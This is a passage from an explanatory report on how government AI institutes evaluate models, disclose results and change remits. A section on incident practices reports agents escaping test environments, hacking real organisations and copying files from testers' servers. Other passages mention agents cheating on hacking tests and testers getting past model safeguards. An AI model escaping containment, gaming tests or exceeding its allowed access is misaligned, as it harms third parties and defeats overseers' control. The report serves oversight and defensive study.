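Since then, the American institute has mostly published assessments of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers cost, censorship and popularity as well as capabilities and security, and quotes the Secretary of Commerce as saying that "American AI dominates". An evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed in November.

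Three reports from 2026 can be set beside the earlier pair:

| Report | Tests | Set-up disclosed | Results disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and o1, late 2024 | Three or four domains | Tools, attempts, message limits and settings | Many results per task, with standard errors |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Nine benchmarks | Standard Inspect agent, hosting and some token budgets | One rounded score per benchmark, with a margin only for overall ability |
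| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Nine capability benchmarks, plus security and safeguards | Hosting, model version, safeguard settings and one full prompt | One score per benchmark, nearly all with standard errors |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (joint) | Two hacking tests | Attempts and token limit for one of them | Averages, 95% intervals and counts of tasks that reached each milestone |

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) added two useful checks. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's own benchmark results to check that it was running the model properly, and it chose its benchmarks before seeing any scores. On DeepSeek's selection of benchmarks, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's it was about eight months behind. But readers have to consult the 2025 evaluation for some benchmark descriptions and for how CAISI counts tokens. CAISI also estimated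 DeepSeek's score on one hacking benchmark from a subset of the tasks, and marked this clearly.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the safeguards in place during testing more clearly than the Claude report does. In the capability tests, the American models ran without outer protections such as filters, but every model kept its trained refusals. In the safeguard tests, the American models ran as the public would use them. CAISI also printed the prompt it used for mathematics and reported that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

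UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the closest successor to the 2024 joint tests and the least detailed of these reports. It came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The institutes ran only a few tests because of how the company was hosting the model. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

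In the other test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from about 2% to 40%. The institutes warned that the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They also found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

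The joint assessment doesn't state which institute ran which test, how the agent worked or what its prompts were. Without these details, readers can't tell why it gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench when CAISI's own report, dated two weeks earlier, gives 21.4% with a standard error of 0.9. The institutes may have changed the agent, the budget or the scoring.

Disclosure has improved on how the institutes host models and set safeguards, but worsened on individual tasks. Readers can compare two models puzzle by puzzle in the o1 report, but not in the later CAISI reports, which give single scores. CAISI's own draft on benchmarks had suggested in January 2026 that evaluators consider publishing results for individual tasks. Outsiders can test the same version of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, but only because the developer published the weights.

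### The critics' case and the institutes' answers

Complaints about shallow access go back to the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about that release, contrasted Anthropic with DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn down or switch off its safety filters. By the autumn, Anthropic had at least supplied the version without refusals that US AISI used as a judge. The institutes don't claim to have had enough time, and wrote that users would probably find better techniques than theirs for getting more out of the models and getting past Claude's safeguards. They planned more extensive tests after release.

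Another objection is that the institutes couldn't delay a release. Anthropic released Claude even though the testers had got past its safeguards with old attacks. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* argued that the results on biology and safeguards raised "alarming questions about the state of AI safety" and showed why the institutes' work was important. The institutes had already warned against reading their findings as a judgement on whether a model was safe or fit for release. That is fair for such narrow tests, but it also means that the companies alone decided whether to release these models, even after the most thorough public testing of them by any government.

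Rishi Sunak, who set up UK AISI as prime minister, has said that companies "can’t be left to mark their own homework", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institutes can test companies' models, but they publish only some of the results. UK AISI withheld its biology findings on both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 without giving a reason, and the o1 report has no safeguard tests. The institutes also don't say whether the developers could ask for changes before publication. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the government tests but leaves out the results.

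Some biology results and the details of working attacks should probably stay secret, but publishing how long the testers had access would help readers judge the tests without helping an attacker.

The developers made some later results public. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced that British and American government researchers had found previously unknown weaknesses in their models. These announcements show that the testing was useful, but companies have an interest in describing weaknesses they have fixed. UK AISI can also publish quickly on its own. According to The Star, it released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, six days after the company announced the model.

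## What changed when the UK and US institutes turned to security in 2025?

When UK AISI and US AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024, the institutes' remits went beyond what those tests covered. UK AISI had planned to test models for societal harms, and US AISI's mission included risks to individual rights. In 2025 both governments renamed their institutes and put security first.

### The new names and the reasons for them

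Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced the UK institute's turn to security at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the risks that the new name is meant to reflect: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office. According to the press release, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

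Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in the department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, dealt with bias. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country. Although the word "security" might seem to exclude risks from the models themselves, the letter still covered the possibility of such risks, as well as risks from people who misuse models.

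The American announcement, on 3 June 2025, was more combative. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but that CAISI would ensure their systems met national security standards. In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) found this language somewhat contradictory.

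In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI a role in preparing for AI failures. NIST, including CAISI, was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to build "AI Incident Response actions into existing incident response doctrine" (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026).

CAISI became CAISSI in autumn 2026, when the administration adopted "super intelligence" (SI) as its name for all AI. NIST also retitled its general web page on AI *Super intelligence*, but its AI Risk Management Framework kept its name. The new term doesn't imply greater ability, and "SI agent" in current American guidance means an AI agent.

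UK AISI has kept its second name, but in July 2026 the British government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. The fact sheet doesn't mention the Fairness Innovation Challenge, so it doesn't show which department would continue the work on bias that Kyle had described.

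### The mission statements before and after

The US institute's mission changed more than the UK institute's. The 2024 wording below comes from ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) and NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, which both describe US AISI's first strategy. The 2025 wording comes from the Department of Commerce.

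| | US AISI, May 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | "national security, public safety, and individual rights" | "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Main aim | "Advance the science of AI safety" | "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" |
| Work with others | "Support institutions, communities, and coordination around AI safety" | "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards" |

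In the 2025 statement, the word "safety" appears only in the institute's old name. CAISI also received two tasks that weren't in the 2024 goals: assessing "adversary AI systems" and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. NIST has kept both tasks in the center's mission.

According to the UK government's page for the AI Security Institute, its current mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". This wording doesn't exclude any type of risk, and it would have suited the institute equally well under its original name. The exclusion of bias comes from ministers' statements in February 2025.

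### Did the guidance narrow?

Counting publications by subject gives a rough answer. The sample is 21 guides, tools, test reports and articles on evaluation that either institute issued in its own name. It includes those already discussed, plus a set of practices from October 2026. Each publication counts once, under its main subject, even if it is a joint report or a guide with several drafts. Any test of a Chinese model counts under foreign models, whatever it measured. The "before" period for each institute runs to the end of the month in 2025 when it changed its name.

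| Main subject | Before | After | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0 | 0 | None |
| Other societal harms | 0 | 0 | None |
| Cyber, chemical and biological misuse | 4 | 2 | Before: AI 800-1, the safeguard principles, and the tests of Claude and o1. After: UK AISI's work on budgets for cyber tasks and its findings on Mythos |
| Loss of control | 0 | 2 | UK AISI's report on its July 2026 incident, and the October 2026 practices |
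| Foreign models | 0 | 5 | Tests of two DeepSeek releases, two Kimi models and GLM-5.2 |
| Measurement method | 2 | 6 | Before: UK AISI's approach to evaluations, and Inspect. After: the elicitation protocol, the engineering playbook, two studies of cheating, and the drafts on benchmarks and uplift |
| Total | 6 | 15 | |

In this sample, neither institute had published a guide or test mainly about bias before 2025, so the renamings ended a plan rather than an established line of work. UK AISI's 2024 approach is classified here under method, but it included tests for societal harms. The later documents contain no comparable commitment.

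The clearest change is the appearance of five reports on Chinese models, all involving the American centre. One of them, the 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, examined censorship, so the centre still studies some political features of models, but in a competitor's products.

The fall in misuse documents from four to two is less meaningful, because the joint report on Kimi K3 contains only hacking tests and would count as misuse under a different rule. The sample also leaves out research papers and grants. For example, the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* offers researchers up to £200,000 for work on protecting critical industries, preventing misuse and keeping control of capable systems. A complete count could include publications on bias that are not in this sample.

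### Ten practices for incidents during tests

In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. In July, UK AISI also discovered a similar incident in its own cyber test.

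CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly produced the American response, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which came out on 16 October. NIST had held a workshop on the subject in May. The workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (NIST, 2026), distinguish the continuing exchange of safety information from a formal report to a government body, and the October document covers both.

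*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hale says the advice applies especially to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Capability testers often need these models, so good elicitation can make a test more dangerous to run.

The ten practices follow the course of an incident. The examples here imagine an agent that is supposed to attack only a practice network:

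| Stage | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | List the only addresses the agent can contact, and rehearse a shutdown |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Set an alarm for traffic to any other address, and confirm that it works |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Stopping the activity | Save the transcript, and shut down the agent and any copies |
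| Recover | 7. Strengthening containment before restarting | Repair the gap and attack the repaired environment |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Warn the company that the agent hacked |

A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. An agent that guesses a password and copies files from the tester's own server causes a control incident, even though no outsider is harmed. If it does so because an attacker planted a command in a web page, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the action as instructed and the attack as the main cause. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident, such as an attempt to access the server that fails only because the server happened to be switched off.

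The first practice has the most direct consequences for how a tester builds an evaluation. NIST, NSA and CISA advise testers to:

- give an agent access only to what its task requires;
- use computers that they discard after one run, where possible;
- state the limits of the task clearly in its instructions;
- look for places where it could leave copies of itself or messages for other agents;
- send any necessary internet traffic through a monitored gateway;
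- decide in advance how to respond to particular events, and automate the response.

Clear instructions might have prevented some of the cheating in CAISI's earlier hacking tests. But instructions alone don't contain an agent, so the agencies tell testers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.

Several controls are much better than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose agents under test try to reach an outside computer 1,000 times. A control that stops 99% of attempts lets ten through. A second control that independently stops 99% of those reduces the expected number to 0.1. But if both controls depend on the same faulty network setting, the second may stop none of the ten.

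That is one reason not to rely on AI alone to supervise AI, since a monitor may share the weaknesses of the agent it watches. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies did almost exactly this because their tests produced too much data for people to read. The agencies want both people and AI systems to attack the controls before use, with AI attackers limited to settings where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems. They also ask companies to work with independent auditors and to involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart a project.

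The definition of a control incident is the document's weakest part. It depends on the word "significant" and includes breaches of "implicit" policies, which may not be written down. NIST, NSA and CISA ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leave a common scale for future work. Two companies with the same ten escapes could therefore report different numbers of incidents. The agencies' descriptions vary too. In a press release, the NSA (2026) describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", which might exclude the agent that copied files from its tester's server.

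All ten practices are voluntary, though the NSA and the other agencies "strongly encourage" every organisation that uses AI to adopt them. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies ask testers to open a channel for reports from affected outsiders and to coordinate with them after an incident. But a hacked company can't use the guidance to make the tester do either, and may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

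### Three readings of the change

Critics of the renamings had different concerns. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* presented the British change as an end to the institute's attention to bias and free speech. The research institute AI Now was more concerned about the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, which it saw as a sign that the government was turning to military and security uses of AI. It warned that the models' own cyber vulnerabilities made such uses risky. In July 2025 Carvao described the American change as a move from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" towards speed and global competition.

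The best argument for the narrower focus is that few other bodies can test for security risks. Testing whether a model helps with a biological weapon requires secret knowledge and secure facilities, while a university or a bank can test for bias by itself. Kyle's argument that other officials were already working on fairness also has some force. But the institutes sometimes see models before release, and most fairness researchers don't. If a model treats women's loan applications unfairly, an institute with early access could tell the developer before thousands of companies build on it.

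Supporters of both governments' decisions also argued that little had changed. UK AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the institute had focused on security "from the start", and Kyle said its work "won't change". In a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on". In the United States, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the "core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

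The institutes' methods support this reading, since UK AISI continued to develop Inspect, CAISI used it, and the advice on statistics and elicitation became more detailed after 2025. Their remits support it less well. The word "always" is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's 2024 plan to test for societal harms, and the American institute's remit no longer includes a reference to individual rights. Civil-rights groups that wanted tests for discrimination in the 2026 benchmark draft had to ask NIST to add them.

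### The wider scope in Japan and Singapore

Japan and Singapore kept fairness in their guides. The Japan AI Safety Institute asks every red team to consider it. Singapore's IMDA moved in the opposite direction from the UK, adding bias to the Starter Kit after the 2025 consultation.

This contrast exists partly because the guides have different readers. Japan and Singapore write mainly for companies with finished applications, where an unfair loan decision is an ordinary fault that the company can find and fix. The British and American institutes concentrate on the most capable models, whose worst misuse could kill many people. Singapore's kit gives a bank two ways to check whether its loan assistant treats men and women equally, but a bank could follow the British and American advice on benchmarks closely and never check this.

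## How much detail do the guides expect in an evaluation report?

Readers who were not present at a test can judge it only by the report. In the table below, "expected" means the publisher tells testers to record the item. "Suggested" means the publisher recommends the underlying work, or mentions the item as an option, but does not clearly ask for a record. "Absent" means no step or practice covers the item.

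Japanese page numbers refer to the annex of the red-teaming guide, and Singaporean page numbers refer to the Starter Kit. The UK column combines the 2023 paper, the safeguard principles, the elicitation checklist and the log-analysis method that UK AISI shares with CAISI. Plain numbers in the US column refer to practices in the benchmark draft, AI 800-2.

| Report item | Japan | Singapore | UK | US |
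|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Expected, p. 13 | Suggested, p. 31 | Expected, safeguards step 1 | Expected, 1.1 |
| Construct measured | Expected, p. 24 | Suggested, p. 21 | Expected, safeguards step 1 | Expected, 1.1 |
| Dataset | Expected, p. 36 | Suggested, p. 20 | Suggested, safeguards step 3 | Expected, 3.2 |
| Model version | Suggested, p. 14 | Absent | Absent | Expected, 3.2 |
| Settings | Suggested, p. 14 | Absent | Suggested, elicitation checklist | Expected, 3.2 |
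| Elicitation effort | Suggested, p. 35 | Suggested, p. 26 | Expected, elicitation checklist | Suggested, 2.1 |
| Number of trials | Suggested, p. 35 | Suggested, p. 34 | Absent | Suggested, 2.1 |
| Judge validation | Suggested, p. 31 | Suggested, p. 22 | Suggested, log analysis step 6 | Suggested, log analysis step 6 |
| Uncertainty | Absent | Suggested, p. 95 | Absent | Expected, 3.1 |
| Safeguards on or off | Suggested, p. 14 | Suggested, p. 14 | Expected, safeguards step 2 | Suggested, 2.4 |
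| Conflicts of interest | Absent | Absent | Suggested, 2023 paper | Absent |
| Remedies | Expected, p. 45 | Suggested, p. 94 | Suggested, safeguards step 4 | Suggested, AI 800-1 objective 6 |
| Sign-off | Expected, p. 45 | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Much of the difference between the guides comes from who will read the report. In Japan, the main readers are the company's own executives, who need to know what is broken and who will fix it, and who can ask the red team about settings. The American draft also serves outsiders who can't ask the testers, and NIST invited comments from procurement specialists and other users of such reports. The British guides help experts judge a developer's claims about safeguards, so they are strongest on what the safeguards are and how hard the testers tried. Their gaps on model version and settings matter less to testers who use the Inspect software, which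 records both.

Nothing in Singapore's column is marked "expected" because the Starter Kit is about running tests. IMDA's clearest instruction to write something down is about changes to the pass mark after testing (p. 94). IMDA also hopes companies will eventually compare applications on leaderboards (p. 98), which would be hard without a record of versions and settings.

The Network's July 2026 document fills many of these gaps. Evaluators should record the settings they tried and rejected, with reasons (p. 9), and report any remarks that show the model suspected a test (p. 13). The glossary recommends preregistration, in which a team reviews and approves its experiments and a draft of the results report before starting work on the model (p. 16). This is the document's nearest equivalent to sign-off, but it happens before the test, while Japanese executives approve the repairs afterwards.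 The document has no advice on disclosing conflicts of interest or on which items an evaluator with little money should do first.

### Canada's five minimum items

The fullest official statement on reporting is ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a 2026 post in a series by members of the Network. ISED is Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It wants evaluators to be as open as they safely can, and to disclose at least:

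1. the purpose of the test and the situations it applies to;
2. what they measured and how;
3. the model or system they tested, with its settings;
4. the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty;
5. any conflicts of interest.

The four countries' guides mostly lack the fifth item, conflicts of interest. An evaluator paid by the developer may still do honest work, but readers who know about the payment can decide whether they want a second test. Unfortunately, the post's opening summary gives a different list of five, with advice on withholding information in place of conflicts of interest, so a hurried reader could easily miss the item.

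ISED's guidance is also more specific about method than most official guides. If a language model marked the answers, the report should give the judge's version and prompt, and explain how far people checked its marks. If people marked the answers, the report should include the instructions they were given. The dataset description should cover its languages, its age and any questions whose answers change over time, such as who is prime minister of Canada. ISED wants confidence intervals in almost all reports.

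### What to withhold, and from whom

ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough detail to understand the results without learning how to misuse the model. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, can see more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need every detail of a weakness to fix it.

| Evaluators may withhold | Reason | What they can still publish |
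|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers about weapons or cyberattacks | They could help an attacker | How they built and checked the dataset, and perhaps invented examples |
| Methods that got past safeguards | They would serve as instructions | A general description of the test |
| Some ordinary test items | Developers may train models on them | The remaining items |

Withheld items can also reveal whether a model has seen the published ones. Suppose an evaluator randomly divides 400 questions, publishes 300 and keeps 100. A later model gets 90% of the published questions right and 80% of the private ones. The margin of error for the difference is

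1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 100) ≈ 0.085,

or 8.5 percentage points, so the 10-point gap is fairly good evidence that the model learned from the published set. With only 30 private questions, the margin would be nearly 15 points and the same gap would prove little. ISED treats the right share as an open question but thinks it has to be large, because developers can also use published questions to generate similar training data. The cost is that outsiders can't check the private questions for mistakes.

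### From one sentence to a full entry

Suppose the bank announces that "the chatbot refused 96% of harmful requests". The invented entry below adds the details a reader would need and shows which guides call for each detail or recommend the work needed to produce it. The Network's document doesn't cover refusal tests (p. 3), but its advice on records applies equally to them.

| Item | Entry | Who asks for it |
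|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether to open the chatbot to all customers; pass mark of 95%, set before testing | CAISI, practice 1.1; IMDA, p. 34 |
| Construct | How often the chatbot refuses to help with fraud or money laundering; no other harms tested | The Network, p. 4 |
| Dataset | 250 requests in English, written by the bank's fraud team in September 2026; 50 published | ISED |
| Needless refusals | The chatbot also refused 9 of 100 harmless requests that sounded suspicious | IMDA, p. 68 |
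| Version and settings | Dated model version, hosting company, hidden instructions and temperature, all listed in an appendix | The Network, pp. 10 and 12 |
| Safeguards | All filters on, as for customers | The Network, p. 10; UK AISI, safeguards step 2 |
| Elicitation effort | Plain requests only, with no attack techniques; two testers for three days | UK AISI, elicitation checklist; UK government, 2023 paper |
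| Trials | Five per request: 1,200 refusals and 50 harmful answers; 30 requests got at least one harmful answer | The Network, p. 10 |
| Judge validation | A language model marked the responses; staff confirmed all 50 harmful answers, checked 150 refusals and found one error | IMDA, p. 22; the Network, p. 10 |
| Uncertainty | 96.0%, plus or minus 1.6 percentage points for similar requests | CAISI, practice 3.1 |
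| Conflicts of interest | The bank tested its own product | ISED |
| Remedies | Change the filters and repeat the test within a month | Japan AI Safety Institute, pp. 45–46 |
| Sign-off | The chief risk officer approved the repair plan | Japan AI Safety Institute, p. 45 |

The original sentence was true, but the entry makes it much less reassuring. A customer who made each request five times would get at least one harmful answer to 12% of them. The average alone couldn't show this, since 50 harmful answers could come from 10 requests that produced one every time (4% of the requests) or from 50 that each produced one once (20%).

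The bank also passed its own test only narrowly. If the staff's sample is typical, the judge missed about eight harmful answers among the 1,200 supposed refusals, so the refusal rate is closer to 95.4%. Even without this correction, the margin of error extends below the pass mark. The testers used no attack techniques, so the result gives little information about how the system would respond to a determined criminal.

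### A stricter standard for dangerous capabilities

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard covers threat relevance, test construction and scoring, elicitation, model performance, comparison with people, and interpretation. Most official guides have some version of the first four. The stricter demands mainly concern the last two, and ask a developer to state:

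- which results would show that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability;
- who the human participants were, how the researchers recruited them and how their test differed from the model's;
- what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong, and whether it chose this test in advance;
- how it expects models to perform in the near future;
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release;
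- any notable disagreements about what the results mean.

These details make it harder to explain away an awkward score. If a developer writes beforehand that a score above the experts' average would be alarming, it can't easily decide afterwards that the experts were a poor comparison. The 2024 joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 would not have met the requirement about time. But the checklist has no item for conflicts of interest, so ISED's short list is stricter on that point.

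McCaslin and colleagues, drawing largely on earlier reviews, write that developers' reports often omit basic methods. Some describe a model as better than the average human without specifying which humans. Others give results only for a model with its safeguards on, which understates how dangerous it would be if someone bypassed them. Companies also alter public benchmarks without properly explaining the changes. An altered test may well be better, but readers can't compare its scores with those from the original.

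When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing them to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and printing its statement in the report. This is better than only dividing information by audience, as ISED does, because the public learns that someone outside the company has checked the withheld details. It works less well when an institute itself withholds information, as UK AISI did with its biology findings in 2024, though another member of the Network could check those findings.

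### What is missing from published results

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured the gaps on a much larger scale. It combined existing databases into a public site that covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt format, was missing. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported results, the outside evaluators had provided 16.6% of these details and the developers none.

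Results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs came from only one party, so readers usually have no second score for comparison. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Different test software is one possible cause. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that nominally identical tests can give scores up to 20 percentage points apart. Researchers at the company Hugging Face traced one model's conflicting scores to the programs that ran the benchmark.

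Reuel and colleagues also found that the typical benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the items on their list. That figure depends on the length of the list, and their software may have missed details that appear in a paper but not in a database. The missing temperatures and prompts are stronger evidence of poor reporting, because these entries are short and an evaluator already has them when the test runs.

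### Fixed or flexible templates

A fixed template makes omissions obvious. It also helps staff who must finish a report shortly before a release, which is one reason McCaslin and colleagues give for their three-page form. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal despite its similar name, likewise argues that even important discoveries can distort a science that lacks reliable reporting conventions.

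Reuel and colleagues are less optimistic about forms. They point out that evaluators have to copy the same information into several documents, and that few have adopted such paperwork. Their cards therefore take most of their content from existing records and remain usable when fields are empty. The project's website, EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, treats an empty field as "a claim not made" rather than an error. This suits a large database but is too lenient for a safety report. If a developer leaves "safeguards on or off" blank, readers can't interpret the score.

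ISED expects templates to become more common and refers evaluators to one from the American centre, but it warns that rigid templates could encourage gaming or hold back new methods. Gaming is a real risk because a complete form can describe a bad test. For example, a bank that sent its chatbot ten easy requests could fill in every row of the entry above. McCaslin and colleagues say explicitly that their standard rates the reporting and not the evaluation itself.

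The best compromise is probably a short list of required items, close to ISED's five, with extra fields for each kind of test. A benchmark report should give the number of questions and trials, while a red-team report should give the attackers' skills, the time they spent and the methods that succeeded. Evaluators should also have to mark any required item they leave blank as "not tested", "not applicable" or "withheld", and name anyone outside the company who has seen the withheld material.

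## How far do the countries' guides agree?

The countries agree most closely on how to run automated benchmark tests of models. Most of that agreement comes from the Network, which has not yet published common guidance on red-teaming, agents or uplift studies.

### What the Network's members agree on

The Network links government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members removed "safety" from its name and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

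In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight areas of consensus. Evaluators should:

1. decide what an evaluation is for before they build or run it;
2. report their methods openly enough for others to repeat the test;
3. choose between measuring a model's best performance and its likely performance in use;
4. check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short;
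5. describe each evaluation separately;
6. make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
7. give uncertainty estimates and test under realistic conditions;
8. consider different languages and cultures.

Few evaluators would object to any of these, partly because none sets a number or requires a particular method. Members and companies had not settled five questions: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm, what to prioritise on a small budget, what to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test systems as well as models.

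Individual members have since proposed answers to three of the questions. Singapore wrote about systems, Canada about disclosure, and France's evaluation institute, INESIA, about small budgets. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that INESIA recommends first working out which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. Evaluators can then start with light tests and go deeper only if these find something.

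### Where the best-practice document comes from

The Network completed its guide to automated evaluation in July 2026. Much of it restates or refers to advice that three of the ten members had already published:

| Subject | Main source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives, choice of benchmarks, test design and code | US draft, AI 800-2 | Balance comparability, realism and cost |
| Elicitation | UK AISI's protocol, with the US draft | Tune prompts on different items from those used for the final score |
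| Business aims, trial runs and judges | Singapore's Starter Kit | Decide whether a hiring tool should avoid missing good candidates or avoid passing weak ones |
| Logs and cheating | Work by UK AISI and CAISI | Search transcripts for shortcuts |

The bibliography has no Japanese guide, which is unsurprising because Japan's guides are about finished systems and red-teaming. The Network says this document builds on the US draft, so their similarity is only weak evidence that countries reached the same view independently.

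The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) has a narrow scope. It excludes red-teaming, agent tests, propensity tests, uplift studies, assessments that need subject experts, and open-world evaluations. It also does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results. The Network plans more guidance, particularly on agents.

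These omissions include most of what the four countries' own guides are for. The agreed text leaves out Japan's red-teaming procedure, the UK's safeguard principles, the new US draft on uplift and much of Singapore's advice on applications. It also doesn't settle how to interpret results, so two institutes could get the same score from a model and disagree about whether it was dangerous. It is therefore fair to say that the Network's members agree on how to run an automated benchmark, but not that governments agree on how to test AI for safety.

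The document also omits some of the February consensus. It has no chapter on reporting and gives no advice on testing in more than one language, although the members agreed that safeguards may work differently across languages.

### What happened when several countries ran the same test

The members have published three joint exercises. All three were mainly meant to improve testing methods, not to judge the models.

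| Exercise | Leaders | Models | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading and multilingual knowledge |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages, and hacking |
| July 2025 | Singapore and UK | Unnamed models | Agents: data leaks and fraud in nine languages, and hacking |

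The first exercise gives the clearest comparison between countries because three institutes ran the same two benchmarks on the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores:

| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics (accuracy) | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 96.4% ± 0.5 |
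| SQuAD2.0, reading comprehension (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, the institutes shared their code and logs and traced the differences to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text the model could write. Singapore's corrected score was close to the American one.

The gap on SQuAD2.0 had a different cause. The US team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The UK and US scores differ by 9.4 points, although each has a margin of error of less than half a point, so someone who read only one of the results would have thought it far more certain than it was.

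Both scores are valid. The American one is closer to the model's best performance, and the British one shows what a user with a plain prompt might get. The Network's 2026 document allows either approach if it suits the evaluator's purpose, so two institutes could follow it and still publish scores nine points apart, though they would have to record why.

For the hacking tests in February 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed on prompts beforehand and all used Inspect to study the results. This saved time, according to the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

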